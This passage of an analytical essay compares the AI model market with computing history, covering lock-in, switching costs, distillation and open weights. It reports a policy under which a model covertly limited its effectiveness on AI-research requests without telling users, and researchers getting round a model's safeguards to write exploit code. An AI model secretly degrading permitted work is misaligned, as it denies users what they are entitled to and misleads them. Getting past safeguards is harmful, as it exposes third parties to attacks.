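Not all complaints of this kind come from incumbents. In the 1980s, the firms that objected to a dominant company withholding what they needed were mostly smaller ones, such as Amdahl and Memorex. Microsoft, which is complaining about AI developers today, is an incumbent far larger than they are, but it also depends on their models. Battelle's argument is a good reason to check whether customers who have nothing to sell make the same complaint.

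### OpenAI as IBM, and AI in the 1960s

Jack Raines's article *OpenAI is IBM*, written when OpenAI was worth $157 billion, makes the most direct comparison with IBM, but with the IBM of 2002. That year, IBM began renting out computing power by use, four years before Amazon did, but it still lost the cloud market. Raines argued that OpenAI could also pioneer a market and then lose it, because better models were bringing smaller gains, most customers did not need the best one, and competition would push prices down.

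Raines was wrong that progress was levelling off, as models have improved enormously since. He also thought OpenAI's value might stand still for twenty years, but it has not. Sofi reports that Microsoft's stake of about 27 per cent was worth roughly $135 billion after October 2025, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The claim that many customers can manage with a cheaper model has held up better, and it does not depend on a plateau.

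If OpenAI were instead in the position of IBM in 1981, its customers' applications would run on rivals' models with little change, as the PC's programs ran on clones. Nvidia would be the obvious candidate for Intel's role.

Siegler compares Anthropic with Apple, at least in how they defend closed products. Anthropic says it keeps its models closed for safety, and critics call this a cover for its commercial interest. Apple has for years cited security as a reason for controlling the iPhone. Both companies could be sincere, even though these reasons also suit their commercial interests.

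Andrej Karpathy, formerly Tesla's head of AI, compared language models to operating systems in his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*. He likened a few closed models to Windows and macOS, and said that Llama, an open one, might grow into something like Linux. But he thought AI was still at a stage like computing in the 1960s, when computers were so expensive that many users shared one machine remotely. He did not think AI had gone through its personal-computer revolution yet.

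Sharing a computer divides its cost among its users. If twenty people each use a 20,000 machine for an hour a day, they pay 1,000 apiece, while a single person using it for an hour a day would pay the full 20,000. Personal computers took over when the machines became cheap enough that leaving one idle hardly mattered.

AI shows early signs of the same change. Meta says that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. That much hardware is expensive for one person, but the first PCs were expensive too. Karpathy's comparison with Linux now fits less well, because Meta has moved from Llama to the Muse models and keeps the best of them closed.

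### What would count against each comparison

| Comparison | Who draws it | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux and Unix | Zuckerberg | Open models overtake closed ones and become the standard | Open models stay behind, or companies stop publishing good ones |
| Internet platforms | Wheeler | Leading AI firms restrict outsiders as they grow | Leading firms keep access open without anyone forcing them |
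| iPhone and Android | Cox | Both kinds keep many users | Either kind shrinks to a niche |
| Paid and free software | Taboga | Profit moves to firms that own something besides the model | A firm that sells little but its model stays very profitable when free models match it |
| Apple and Microsoft combined | Lambert | Professionals keep paying much more for the best model | The extra price disappears while the best model is still clearly better |
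| Owners who change the rules | Ng | Customers move to models that nobody can withdraw | Customers stay, even with equally good alternatives |
| MS-DOS and PC makers | Sofi | Models become cheap and cloud companies keep the difference | Model prices hold up, or customers keep the savings |
| Upstarts and old software firms | Battelle | The next leaders are startups building new kinds of application | Microsoft, Apple or Google ends up owning the main applications |
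| IBM's early cloud service | Raines | OpenAI ends up with little of the value it pioneered | OpenAI earns large profits for many years |
| Shared computers of the 1960s | Karpathy | People run good models on their own machines once hardware is cheap | Cheap hardware arrives, but most people still use data centres |

Some of these predictions are compatible. Open models could handle most everyday tasks, as Cox and Zuckerberg would expect, while professionals pay heavily for the best closed model, as Lambert expects. Lambert and Raines disagree more directly, because Raines expects customers to choose the cheapest model once several are good enough.

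Most of these writers give no dates, so their predictions are hard to refute. Linux began in 1991 and did not run on more than 90 per cent of the fastest supercomputers until 2010. Someone who believes that open models will win in the same way, counting from the first Llama in 2023, could reasonably ask for until the 2040s to be proved right. Lambert's forecast of five to ten years is much easier to check.

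## Are customers of AI developers locked in?

How hard it is to leave a supplier partly determines whether Lambert or Raines is right about what customers will pay for. Neither a high price nor loyalty is enough to show that customers are locked in.

Suppose a company spends $5 million a year on a closed model, and an open-weight model would do the work equally well for a sixth of the price. Switching would save about $4.2 million a year. If rewriting instructions, testing the new model and retraining staff cost $1 million, the company would recover that cost in about three months. If it stays anyway, either switching would cost it much more than $1 million or it does not think the two models are equally good.

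### Why changing models can be cheap

Most companies that build on a model use it through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends text to the developer's computers and receives text back, and the developer charges by the token, a unit about as long as a short word. Many developers accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so switching developers may take little more than opening a new account and changing the model name in the software.

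Connections to other software have a common format too. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following spring. It is a set of rules that lets a model find and use outside tools, such as a calendar or a customer database. Linking 5 models to 20 tools would take 100 separate connectors without a common format, but with one, each model and tool has to implement the rules only once, for a total of 25 implementations. Anthropic passed MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, so its control is now shared as well as its access being open. But Taboga still counts MCP among the things that lock customers in, because each connection has its own passwords and access rules, which somebody has to set up again for a new supplier.

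Routing services make switching even easier. OpenRouter, the largest, offered more than 500 models through one account in late 2025 and charged a 5.5 per cent fee. A company spending $1 million a year there pays about $55,000 to be able to switch models at any time.

In the 2026 essay *Up the Stack*, Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Kapur, a fellow of the think tank New America, argue that selling access to models is close to a textbook case of ruinous price competition. Suppose two equally good models each cost $2 per million tokens to run. If one developer charges $3, the other can take its customers by charging $2.90. Each has reason to keep undercutting until the price is near $2, which leaves almost nothing to pay for training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed near the front with similar models, and published tests make the similarity easy to see. Narayanan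 and Kapur acknowledge that the textbook theory leaves out switching costs, and much of their essay is about how developers can create them.

Little keeps ordinary chatbot users from switching either, according to the technology analyst Benedict Evans in *How will OpenAI compete?*. ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users in early 2026, but only 5 per cent paid. About 80 per cent had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day, and a chatbot's memory of past conversations is of little use to someone who seldom talks to it. Evans also sees no network effect like the one that protected Windows, because someone using an app built on an AI model usually doesn't know or care which model it is.

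AI may also make switching itself easier. The work of converting programs kept many System/360 customers from moving to Honeywell, and coding agents now do that kind of work quickly. In Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5, the payments company Stripe reported that the model had made a change throughout a program of 50 million lines in one day, which would have taken a team more than two months. Anthropic chose this success story to promote its own product, but even a much smaller time saving would weaken any lock-in that depends on rewriting code.

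Many companies already use more than one model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) covers firms that buy models through Microsoft's cloud service. The share using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent in mid-2025. But most of those firms gave over 90 per cent of their use to a single model, so they were probably just trying out the others.

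A more recent and higher figure comes from Messer (2026), *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, which includes a chart in which the share of enterprises running at least three families of models rises from 68 to 81 per cent. The chart's caption has no dates or survey name, and Messer is an entrepreneur who wants companies to run dozens of specialised models. Even a company that uses three families might find each hard to replace, for example if it writes code with one and searches its documents with another.

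### How developers can make it expensive

Developers have a strong reason to make it harder for customers to leave. Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that the industry will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. At a net profit margin of 5 per cent, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year to recover that over five years, and the higher figure is about a quarter of the world's output. Sellers of business software have kept gross margins of 75 per cent or more for decades, partly because their products are hard to replace. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI developers to copy them by selling products and services built around the model.

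Stored information is one way to lock customers in. A business assistant accumulates a memory of past work, an index of the company's documents, written procedures and tests. The underlying model may be easy to replace, but a rival's assistant would start without any of these. This lock-in may be weaker than it sounds, because for now much of the most useful company data sits in older systems, such as Salesforce and SAP, that AI developers do not control.

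Messer compares the risk to Oracle's databases. SQL, the usual language for querying a database, is a public standard, but Oracle added its own language, PL/SQL, which ran faster and could do more. Customers spent years writing business rules in PL/SQL and had to rewrite them if they left Oracle. Something similar could happen if companies connect their tools through MCP, an open protocol, but write their procedures in a format that only one developer's products understand.

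AI agents embedded in daily work could make it harder for customers to switch developers. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which Narayanan and Kapur describe as perhaps the first major release designed to work like a colleague rather than a tool. An agent that works with every team picks up knowledge that nobody has written down. They warn that a company will be unable to get rid of the agent unless it can take that knowledge elsewhere, and they expect companies to resist such agents for that reason.

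Contracts can lock customers in as soon as they sign. Suppose a company promises to spend $1 million with a developer this year and has spent $600,000 by July. If it moves the rest of its work to a rival, it still owes the developer $400,000, so the rival would have to charge nothing to match the cost of staying. IBM's two-year leases of 1971 had a milder version of this penalty. But the lock-in ends when the contract does, and large buyers can negotiate the terms.

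Bundling helps the established software companies more than the AI developers. Microsoft can put its assistant, Copilot, into office software that businesses already buy, and Google can do the same with Gemini. If OpenAI charges one of these customers $20 a month per employee, its assistant must be worth $20 more than one that appears to be free. Independent software firms had the same problem before IBM unbundled its software. OpenAI and Anthropic have no office software to bundle with, and they often rent computers from the companies that do.

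Habit is the hardest form of lock-in to measure. Employees learn how to direct one developer's agents and may lose some of their ability to do the work unaided. Some users grow attached to a model's manner. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, so many users objected that the company brought it back. Buyers of advice or writing often cannot judge its quality even after receiving it, so they tend to stay with a name they trust.

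Other attempts at lock-in have failed so far. OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT attracted too little work from outside developers to keep customers from leaving, and Anthropic still has too few plugins to make much difference. Narayanan and Kapur make a good case that developers want lock-in and have several ways to create it, but they have much less evidence that customers are already locked in.

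### Experience with one model

A company that uses an AI model for a year learns which instructions work, where the model fails and how to test it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, built a mathematical model of what happens when much of this experience is useful only with one developer's models.

Suppose adapting any model from scratch costs 100, and a company's experience with one developer's model cuts the cost of adapting that developer's next model by 60, to 40. The developer has also published tools and documentation that help with any model, and these cut the cost of adapting a rival's model by 20, to 80. The switching cost is the difference, 40. If half of the company's experience also helped with the rival's model, adapting that model would cost 50, and the switching cost would fall to 10.

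In the researchers' model, a developer sets its fee and its degree of openness before a rival arrives, knowing that the customer may later leave. Openness means how much information and how many tools and rights the developer gives to those who adapt its AI model. If the customer's experience with the AI model matters little, the developer opens up fully, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. If experience matters more, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, so the developer withholds information that would also help the rival. If it matters a great deal, the developer cuts its fee so that the customer uses the AI model heavily, and it can be more open because the customer's experience will keep them. A low price and generous documentation can therefore be part of a plan to lock customers in.

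Xu and colleagues also find that a rule requiring full openness can backfire. If the customer is going to leave anyway, the developer has no reason to charge a low fee at the start, and the customer may then invest less in the product. This problem can disappear when experience is easy to transfer. The effect of such a rule therefore depends largely on how much of a company's experience transfers, which cannot be determined from a theoretical model.

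Demirer and colleagues found that on OpenRouter, new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mainly took users from earlier Sonnet models and had little effect on other developers' models. Users may have stayed with Sonnet because they had experience with it or simply because they preferred it. Greenstein had the same difficulty telling federal offices that were tied to their computer supplier from those that were satisfied with it.

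Lock-in can do harm besides raising prices. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a customer who can monitor an AI system for harm and seek compensation from the supplier. They divide the customer's chance of recovering its losses by 1 + *s*, where *s* is the switching cost, so the chance falls by half at *s* = 1 and to a tenth at *s* = 9. A customer who can do little with evidence of harm has less reason to collect it, so the supplier has less reason to prevent harm. In their example, raising the switching cost from 1 to 9 raises the probability of harm from 0.27 to 0.37. They chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not measure them.

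### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) examined usage on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80 per cent of tokens and 96 per cent of revenue, although open models scored about 90 per cent as high on a test of graduate-level science.

Accounts of this study give different price gaps between closed and open models. Taboga writes that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones, but gives prices of $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, a ratio of about eight. Nagle and Yue's paper contains both comparisons. In one, open models cost 15.66 per cent as much as closed ones, which makes closed models about 6.4 times as expensive. In the other, which uses the average prices for summer 2025 ($1.86 and $0.23), open models cost 87 per cent less, the figure MIT Sloan repeats in its summary. Both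 averages give more weight to the models people used most, so they probably differ because they cover different weeks or combine the prices differently. Both also use only the price of the text customers send, not the higher price of the text they get back.

In some cases an open model was both cheaper and better on the tests. Qwen 235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding at about a tenth of the price, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue estimate that moving customers to open models in all such cases would have saved about $25 billion across the market in 2025. They extrapolated this figure from a service with about 1 per cent of the market, and they assume that only test scores and price matter to customers.

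Taboga regards the higher price that customers paid for closed models as evidence of switching costs. This evidence is weak because OpenRouter's customers can change models with very little effort, so the work of reconnecting their software probably didn't keep them using closed models in 2025. They may have found the closed models better at their own tasks, trusted the suppliers more or been unwilling to use Chinese models. Nagle and Yue mention several such explanations and say they cannot separate them.

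Customers' choices then changed quickly. The table uses Taboga's estimates of weekly usage on OpenRouter, in trillions of tokens. The four laboratories are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models | Four US labs' closed models | Everything else | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
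| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The four labs' volume grew nearly fortyfold in eighteen months. In the last six of those months, it grew almost threefold, while all other volume grew almost sixteenfold. If most of the growth came from new uses, the four labs could have lost most of their share without losing any customers. Some customers did leave, however. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

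OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handles between 0.3 and about 1 per cent of the total. Its customers have chosen a service whose main attraction is easy switching, while large companies often buy directly from a developer. The figures also leave out chatbot subscriptions and open models that companies run on their own computers. Nagle and Yue think their sample leans towards open models, so closed models probably have a larger share elsewhere.

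Tokens also exaggerate the commercial importance of cheap models. If the four labs' 23 per cent of tokens had sold at $1.86 per million and the rest at $0.23, the labs would still have received about 71 per cent of the money. (This assumes that prices had not changed since 2025 and that everything else was open, which is not quite true, since other companies sell closed models too.)

### How far open models are behind

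Customers may stay with closed models simply because the models are better. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge into an index. Until July 2026 the best open-weight model on it was GLM-5.2, from China's Zhipu AI, which scored about five points below the best closed model, according to Taboga. Kimi K3 then scored 57 and ranked third overall, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a separate test of long office projects, only Fable 5 beat Kimi K3. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the index.

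Nagle and Yue used a different measure of the gap, the time open models took to match the best closed model. On the science test, this averaged 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025.

The best open models no longer save customers as much money. Taboga reports that running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests in the summer of 2026 cost $2,437 with the open model Kimi K3, $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Claude Fable 5. The two closed models cost 1.4 and 2.3 times as much as Kimi K3 and were more than twice as fast. GLM-5.2 cost $712 but scored lower.

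A company spending $5 million a year on GPT-5.6 Sol would have saved about $1.5 million a year by moving to Kimi K3. If switching cost $1 million, the company would have needed about eight months to recover that, and by then both developers would probably have released better models. When models change this quickly, even a modest switching cost can be a good reason to stay.

### Losing access to Claude Fable 5

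When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, customers had to accept some unusual conditions. Anthropic would keep all their data for 30 days, even if they used the model through another company's cloud service. If an automatic filter linked a request to hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened, and said it affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

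Anthropic's policy was to limit the model's help with AI research without telling users when it did so. It would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development" and "limit effectiveness". The policy appeared only in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanied the release, and it caused an outcry, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. The limits affected people debugging AI code as well as those training rival models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. On 11 June Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible but, as The Next Web (2026) pointed out, kept them in place.

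Hidden limits are particularly bad for a customer choosing between suppliers. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model was bad at the task or Anthropic had weakened it, and so could not compare it fairly with another model.

At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a small group of approved organisations could use. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

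Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that day, that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, and objected that such a narrow finding should not force the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had persuaded the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. These are the company's findings about its own product, although it says government researchers who tested its safeguards also judged them very strong.

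Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic admitted that the filter would also stop harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

The episode is a poor test of switching costs, because customers had been using Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time to build much around it, and many could go back to Opus 4.8. It is better evidence of the danger of depending on one supplier. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised companies to check whether any of their systems still pointed to the withdrawn models, and warned that they would still need a legal review if they moved to another model.

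Buying through a different company did not help, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold the same model under Anthropic's control. Nagle and Yue found a similar arrangement in 2025, when customers could buy Claude Sonnet 4 through five channels, all at the same price. Sixteen competing companies offered DeepSeek-V3, an open model. Switching to another American developer might not have been much safer, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, according to DW.

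It is hard to tell whether the shutdown drove customers to open models, as Ng expected. The four labs' share of OpenRouter traffic fell sharply between January and July 2026, but Taboga's table has no figures for the months in between. Price could explain the fall equally well.

### Nvidia's CUDA and the chip layer

Most customers of AI developers never deal with chips, but the developers and cloud companies do, and they may be more locked in than their customers. CUDA, the software Nvidia released in 2007 for programming its chips, is free but runs only on those chips. Programmers have spent nearly twenty years writing and tuning AI software with it, and a company that buys chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, has to find or write replacements and test them. CUDA also has the network effect that AI models lack, because programmers write for the most widely used chips and buyers choose the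 chips with the most software.

Much of this work falls on a few specialists. Most AI researchers write their programs in PyTorch, free software that began at Meta and also runs on AMD's and Google's chips, so they seldom use CUDA directly. Engineers who tune a model to run as fast as possible often do, so they would have much more code to rewrite if they switched chips.

The size of the buyer matters even more. If moving away from CUDA costs $100 million and another maker's chips are 20 per cent cheaper, a company that spends $10 billion a year on chips saves $2 billion a year and recovers the cost in less than three weeks. A company that spends $10 million a year saves $2 million and takes fifty years to recover it. Google trains its models on chips of its own design, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. A small company cannot afford to do the same work, but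 it can rent computers from a cloud provider that has already done it.

Moving from a closed model to an open one often makes no difference to Nvidia, because both may run on its chips. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. That growth does not prove Nvidia's customers are locked in, because they may prefer its chips, and demand for all AI chips was rising quickly.

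## How does an AI model differ from a 1980s computer platform?

Compaq could copy IBM's BIOS in a clean room because the program was small and did a fixed job that one engineer could describe to another. Nobody can write such a description of an AI model, because even its developer does not know in detail what its billions of numbers do. But a rival can ask the model millions of questions and train another model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, is the closest AI equivalent to clean-room copying.

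### Copying by distillation

Much distillation is uncontroversial. Developers distil their own large models into small, cheap ones, and outsiders can distil an open-weight model if its licence allows it. Thinking Machines, an American startup, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Fortune, 2026).

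Compaq's engineer worked from a manual that IBM had published, whereas anyone who wants to distil Claude, a closed model, needs access to Anthropic's service, which is not sold in China. In February 2026 Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get round this restriction and conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges.

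In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven Chinese developers. The seventh, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
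| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | none | over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, information attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic holds the records, and it competes with the firms it accuses. Taboga calls the claims "contested and unadjudicated" and notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train Kimi K3. Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). On 30 September OpenAI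 also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). This adds some weight to Anthropic's claims, although OpenAI is also a competitor.

The American government made a weaker claim in July, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 partly by distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A Moonshot employee replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). He left out the three days in June when customers could also use Fable 5, but Moonshot still had very little time. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot sent Claude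 almost 300,000 requests over ten days, and the vast majority went to the older Opus models.

Distillation also raises a different legal question from cloning the BIOS. Copyright protected the text of IBM's program, but experts quoted by Shen say a model's output is not copyrighted, so a distiller does not need a clean room. Opening accounts under false names and breaking a supplier's terms are separate wrongs. The July letter's signatories defend distillation as a technique but accept that unlawful extraction needs a legal remedy. Critics also call Anthropic an awkward accuser because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

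Compaq's copy did the whole job, and a distilled model may not. Taboga explains why with a formula from research on imitation. Suppose a copy has a small chance ε of departing from its teacher at each step of a task. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in a task of T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If ε, the chance that a copy departs from its teacher at any given step, is 1 per cent, the chance that it departs at least once is about 10 per cent over 10 steps, 63 per cent over 100 and more than 99 per cent over 500. Such a copy will therefore look excellent on short questions but depart somewhere in almost every long project.

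It matters when a copy departs from its teacher because the copy learned only from situations the teacher reached. After making a mistake, the copy faces a situation for which it has no example, and it may go further wrong. Developers train leading models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A model trained this way has made its own mistakes and learned to recover from them.

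The formula probably exaggerates the problem, because a different step is often just another way of doing the job. A developer can also distil a model first and then let it practise, so the final product may do better than imitation alone would allow. Anthropic alleges that Chinese developers used Claude to write practice tasks and grade answers, which would help with the second stage.

Test results on K3 are mixed. In a simulated attack on a company network, set by American and British government testers, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. But only Fable 5 beat K3 on long office projects, which also have many steps. The gap may instead exist because Moonshot had fewer chips or gave K3 less practice at hacking.

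Closed developers can make distillation harder by hiding the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and several now hide it or show only a summary. IBM did something similar when it withdrew its source code in 1983. Both changes also made it harder for honest customers to find out why the product had gone wrong.

Compaq had to match IBM's BIOS closely, or existing programs would fail. But applications built on AI mostly send and receive ordinary language, so they will usually work with any rival model that is good enough. In this respect, the AI market is easier to enter than the PC market was, at least for a firm that can afford to train a model.

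### Who pays for the next model

Few firms can afford to train a leading AI model. Copying the IBM PC's BIOS cost Compaq about $1 million, according to PBS, and Linus Torvalds began Linux on a PC he owned. Taboga cites estimates that the computing used for training cost $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Those were older and smaller efforts than today's. DeepSeek reported spending only about $5.6 million on the model on which it built R1, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts have doubted it. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026, two months before it launched K3.

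The difference affects what happens when a sponsor leaves. If Intel stopped contributing to Linux, other firms would have to replace about a tenth of the work, and they already have all the code. If Moonshot stopped publishing models, its customers would keep K3, but nobody could make a successor without spending a great deal of money. CentOS was much easier to replace because volunteers and small firms only had to rebuild a product from published code.

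Customers can still improve the model they have. Fortune reports that the startup Cursor used Kimi to help build Composer 2, its coding agent. Extra training like this is much cheaper than training a new model from scratch and may be enough for a company with a narrow task, but the improved model is unlikely to keep up with the best models for long.

Governments, as well as companies, might end open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that people have predicted since January 2025 that the Chinese government would stop them, but they have continued. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for open source and "security and controllability" in the same speech. Webster concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance the two. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai chose to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of cyberattacks, and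 gave selected security partners access first, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Those who expect open releases to continue can argue that publishing models benefits the developer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions after others begin hosting its model. He thinks wide adoption gives a smaller firm influence that it could not gain with its own hardware. There are also several such firms, so the supply of open models would continue if one stopped releasing them. This argument is reasonable for the next few years, but it makes the supply depend on commercial strategy, which can change quickly, as Meta's has.

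Governments could pay instead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the data. That model is much smaller than K3.

### Weights and source code

The Swiss release is unusual, because most developers that call a model open publish only the weights. Weights are more like the object code that IBM's customers received after 1983 than like Linux's source code. A computer can run them, but a person learns almost nothing from reading them. A programmer with the source of Linux can find the line that causes a fault, change it and rebuild the system at little cost. Someone who dislikes a model's answers has no such line to change, but can train the model further on examples of better answers, which is much easier than altering object code.

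Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, argue that writers on AI often borrow the meaning of "open" from free software, although it does not fit AI. They examine the model and everything else that goes into an AI system, including data, human labour, programming tools and computing power. They argue that openness can let outsiders inspect a system, reuse it and build on it, but that by itself it does little to reduce the power of the large companies that own the computers and data. Talk of openness can even help those companies, they add, as free software sometimes did.

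Some developers now publish more. Taboga notes that Nvidia has released training data and recipes for some of its Nemotron models. Mozilla, however, examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the information about data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source. Even with a complete recipe, rebuilding a large model means paying for the training again, whereas anyone can rebuild Linux on a laptop.

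Whether a model's weights alone are enough depends on what a customer wants. A company that fears losing access to its supplier needs only the weights, since it can run them for as long as it likes. A firm that hopes to compete with the developer needs much more. A hospital or government office that must know what went into a model can't learn this from the weights alone, though it would learn even less about the training of a closed model. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that such uncertainty should make organisations cautious. PC buyers in the 1980s managed without the source code of MS-DOS because they benefited from competition between the makers of compatible machines.

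### Running a model for customers

Each PC clone came with its own processor, so Microsoft needed no extra computers when another million people bought MS-DOS. A company that sells access to a model has to supply the computing for every question. When Moonshot launched K3 in July 2026, requests in the first 48 hours far exceeded its forecasts and took its computers close to their limit, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscribers and kept its capacity for existing ones.

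K3's weights are public, but the model is too large for people to run at home. It has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, the weights fill 2,800 gigabytes, more than five times the memory of the largest Apple desktop that Meta recommends for its own open model. Compressing the weights would help, but K3 would still need specialised machines. An ordinary customer who wants to use an open model of this size has to buy it as a service, along with the tools, search systems and guarantees that Taboga lists.

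But the buyer can choose who provides the service. Chan argues that by releasing K3's weights Moonshot could draw on computers that other companies had already bought, and he expected cloud services such as Databricks to offer the model. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since published the weights under a custom licence. Clone makers similarly supplied machines based on IBM's design in the early 1980s, when IBM could not make enough PCs. That precedent is encouraging for Moonshot's customers but should worry Moonshot, because the sellers of K3 can undercut one another as the clone makers did, while Moonshot has to recover the cost of training.

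Customers who buy from the developer face a risk that PC buyers did not, because they cannot see which model is answering. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as their own, exposing confidential data to a company the customers had not chosen. Moonshot's customers could have avoided this by running Kimi themselves or paying a host they trusted. Governments have also begun to worry about where data goes. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal computer systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar rule that July. Taboga argues that such rules should treat a service run from China differently from weights downloaded to a local computer, which do not have to send the developer anything.

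### Weights that nobody can recall

A faulty PC clone mostly harmed its owner, but an AI model that helps somebody attack a hospital's network harms people who never bought it. The developer of an open-weight model can do little about such misuse afterwards. A closed developer can shut its model down, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and can also monitor requests, block dangerous ones and ban users.

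In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute lists benefits of open weights, including private use, low cost and safety research that needs access to the model. But it explains that once developers release the weights, they permanently lose every safeguard except training the model to refuse harmful requests, and people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist clever prompts well.

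The July letter, whose signatories include Microsoft, concedes that open weights carry real risks but argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to find and fix weaknesses first. An open model also lets many researchers look for faults. A closed model can be stolen or can fail without outsiders noticing, and relying on a few closed models leaves everyone exposed if one fails.

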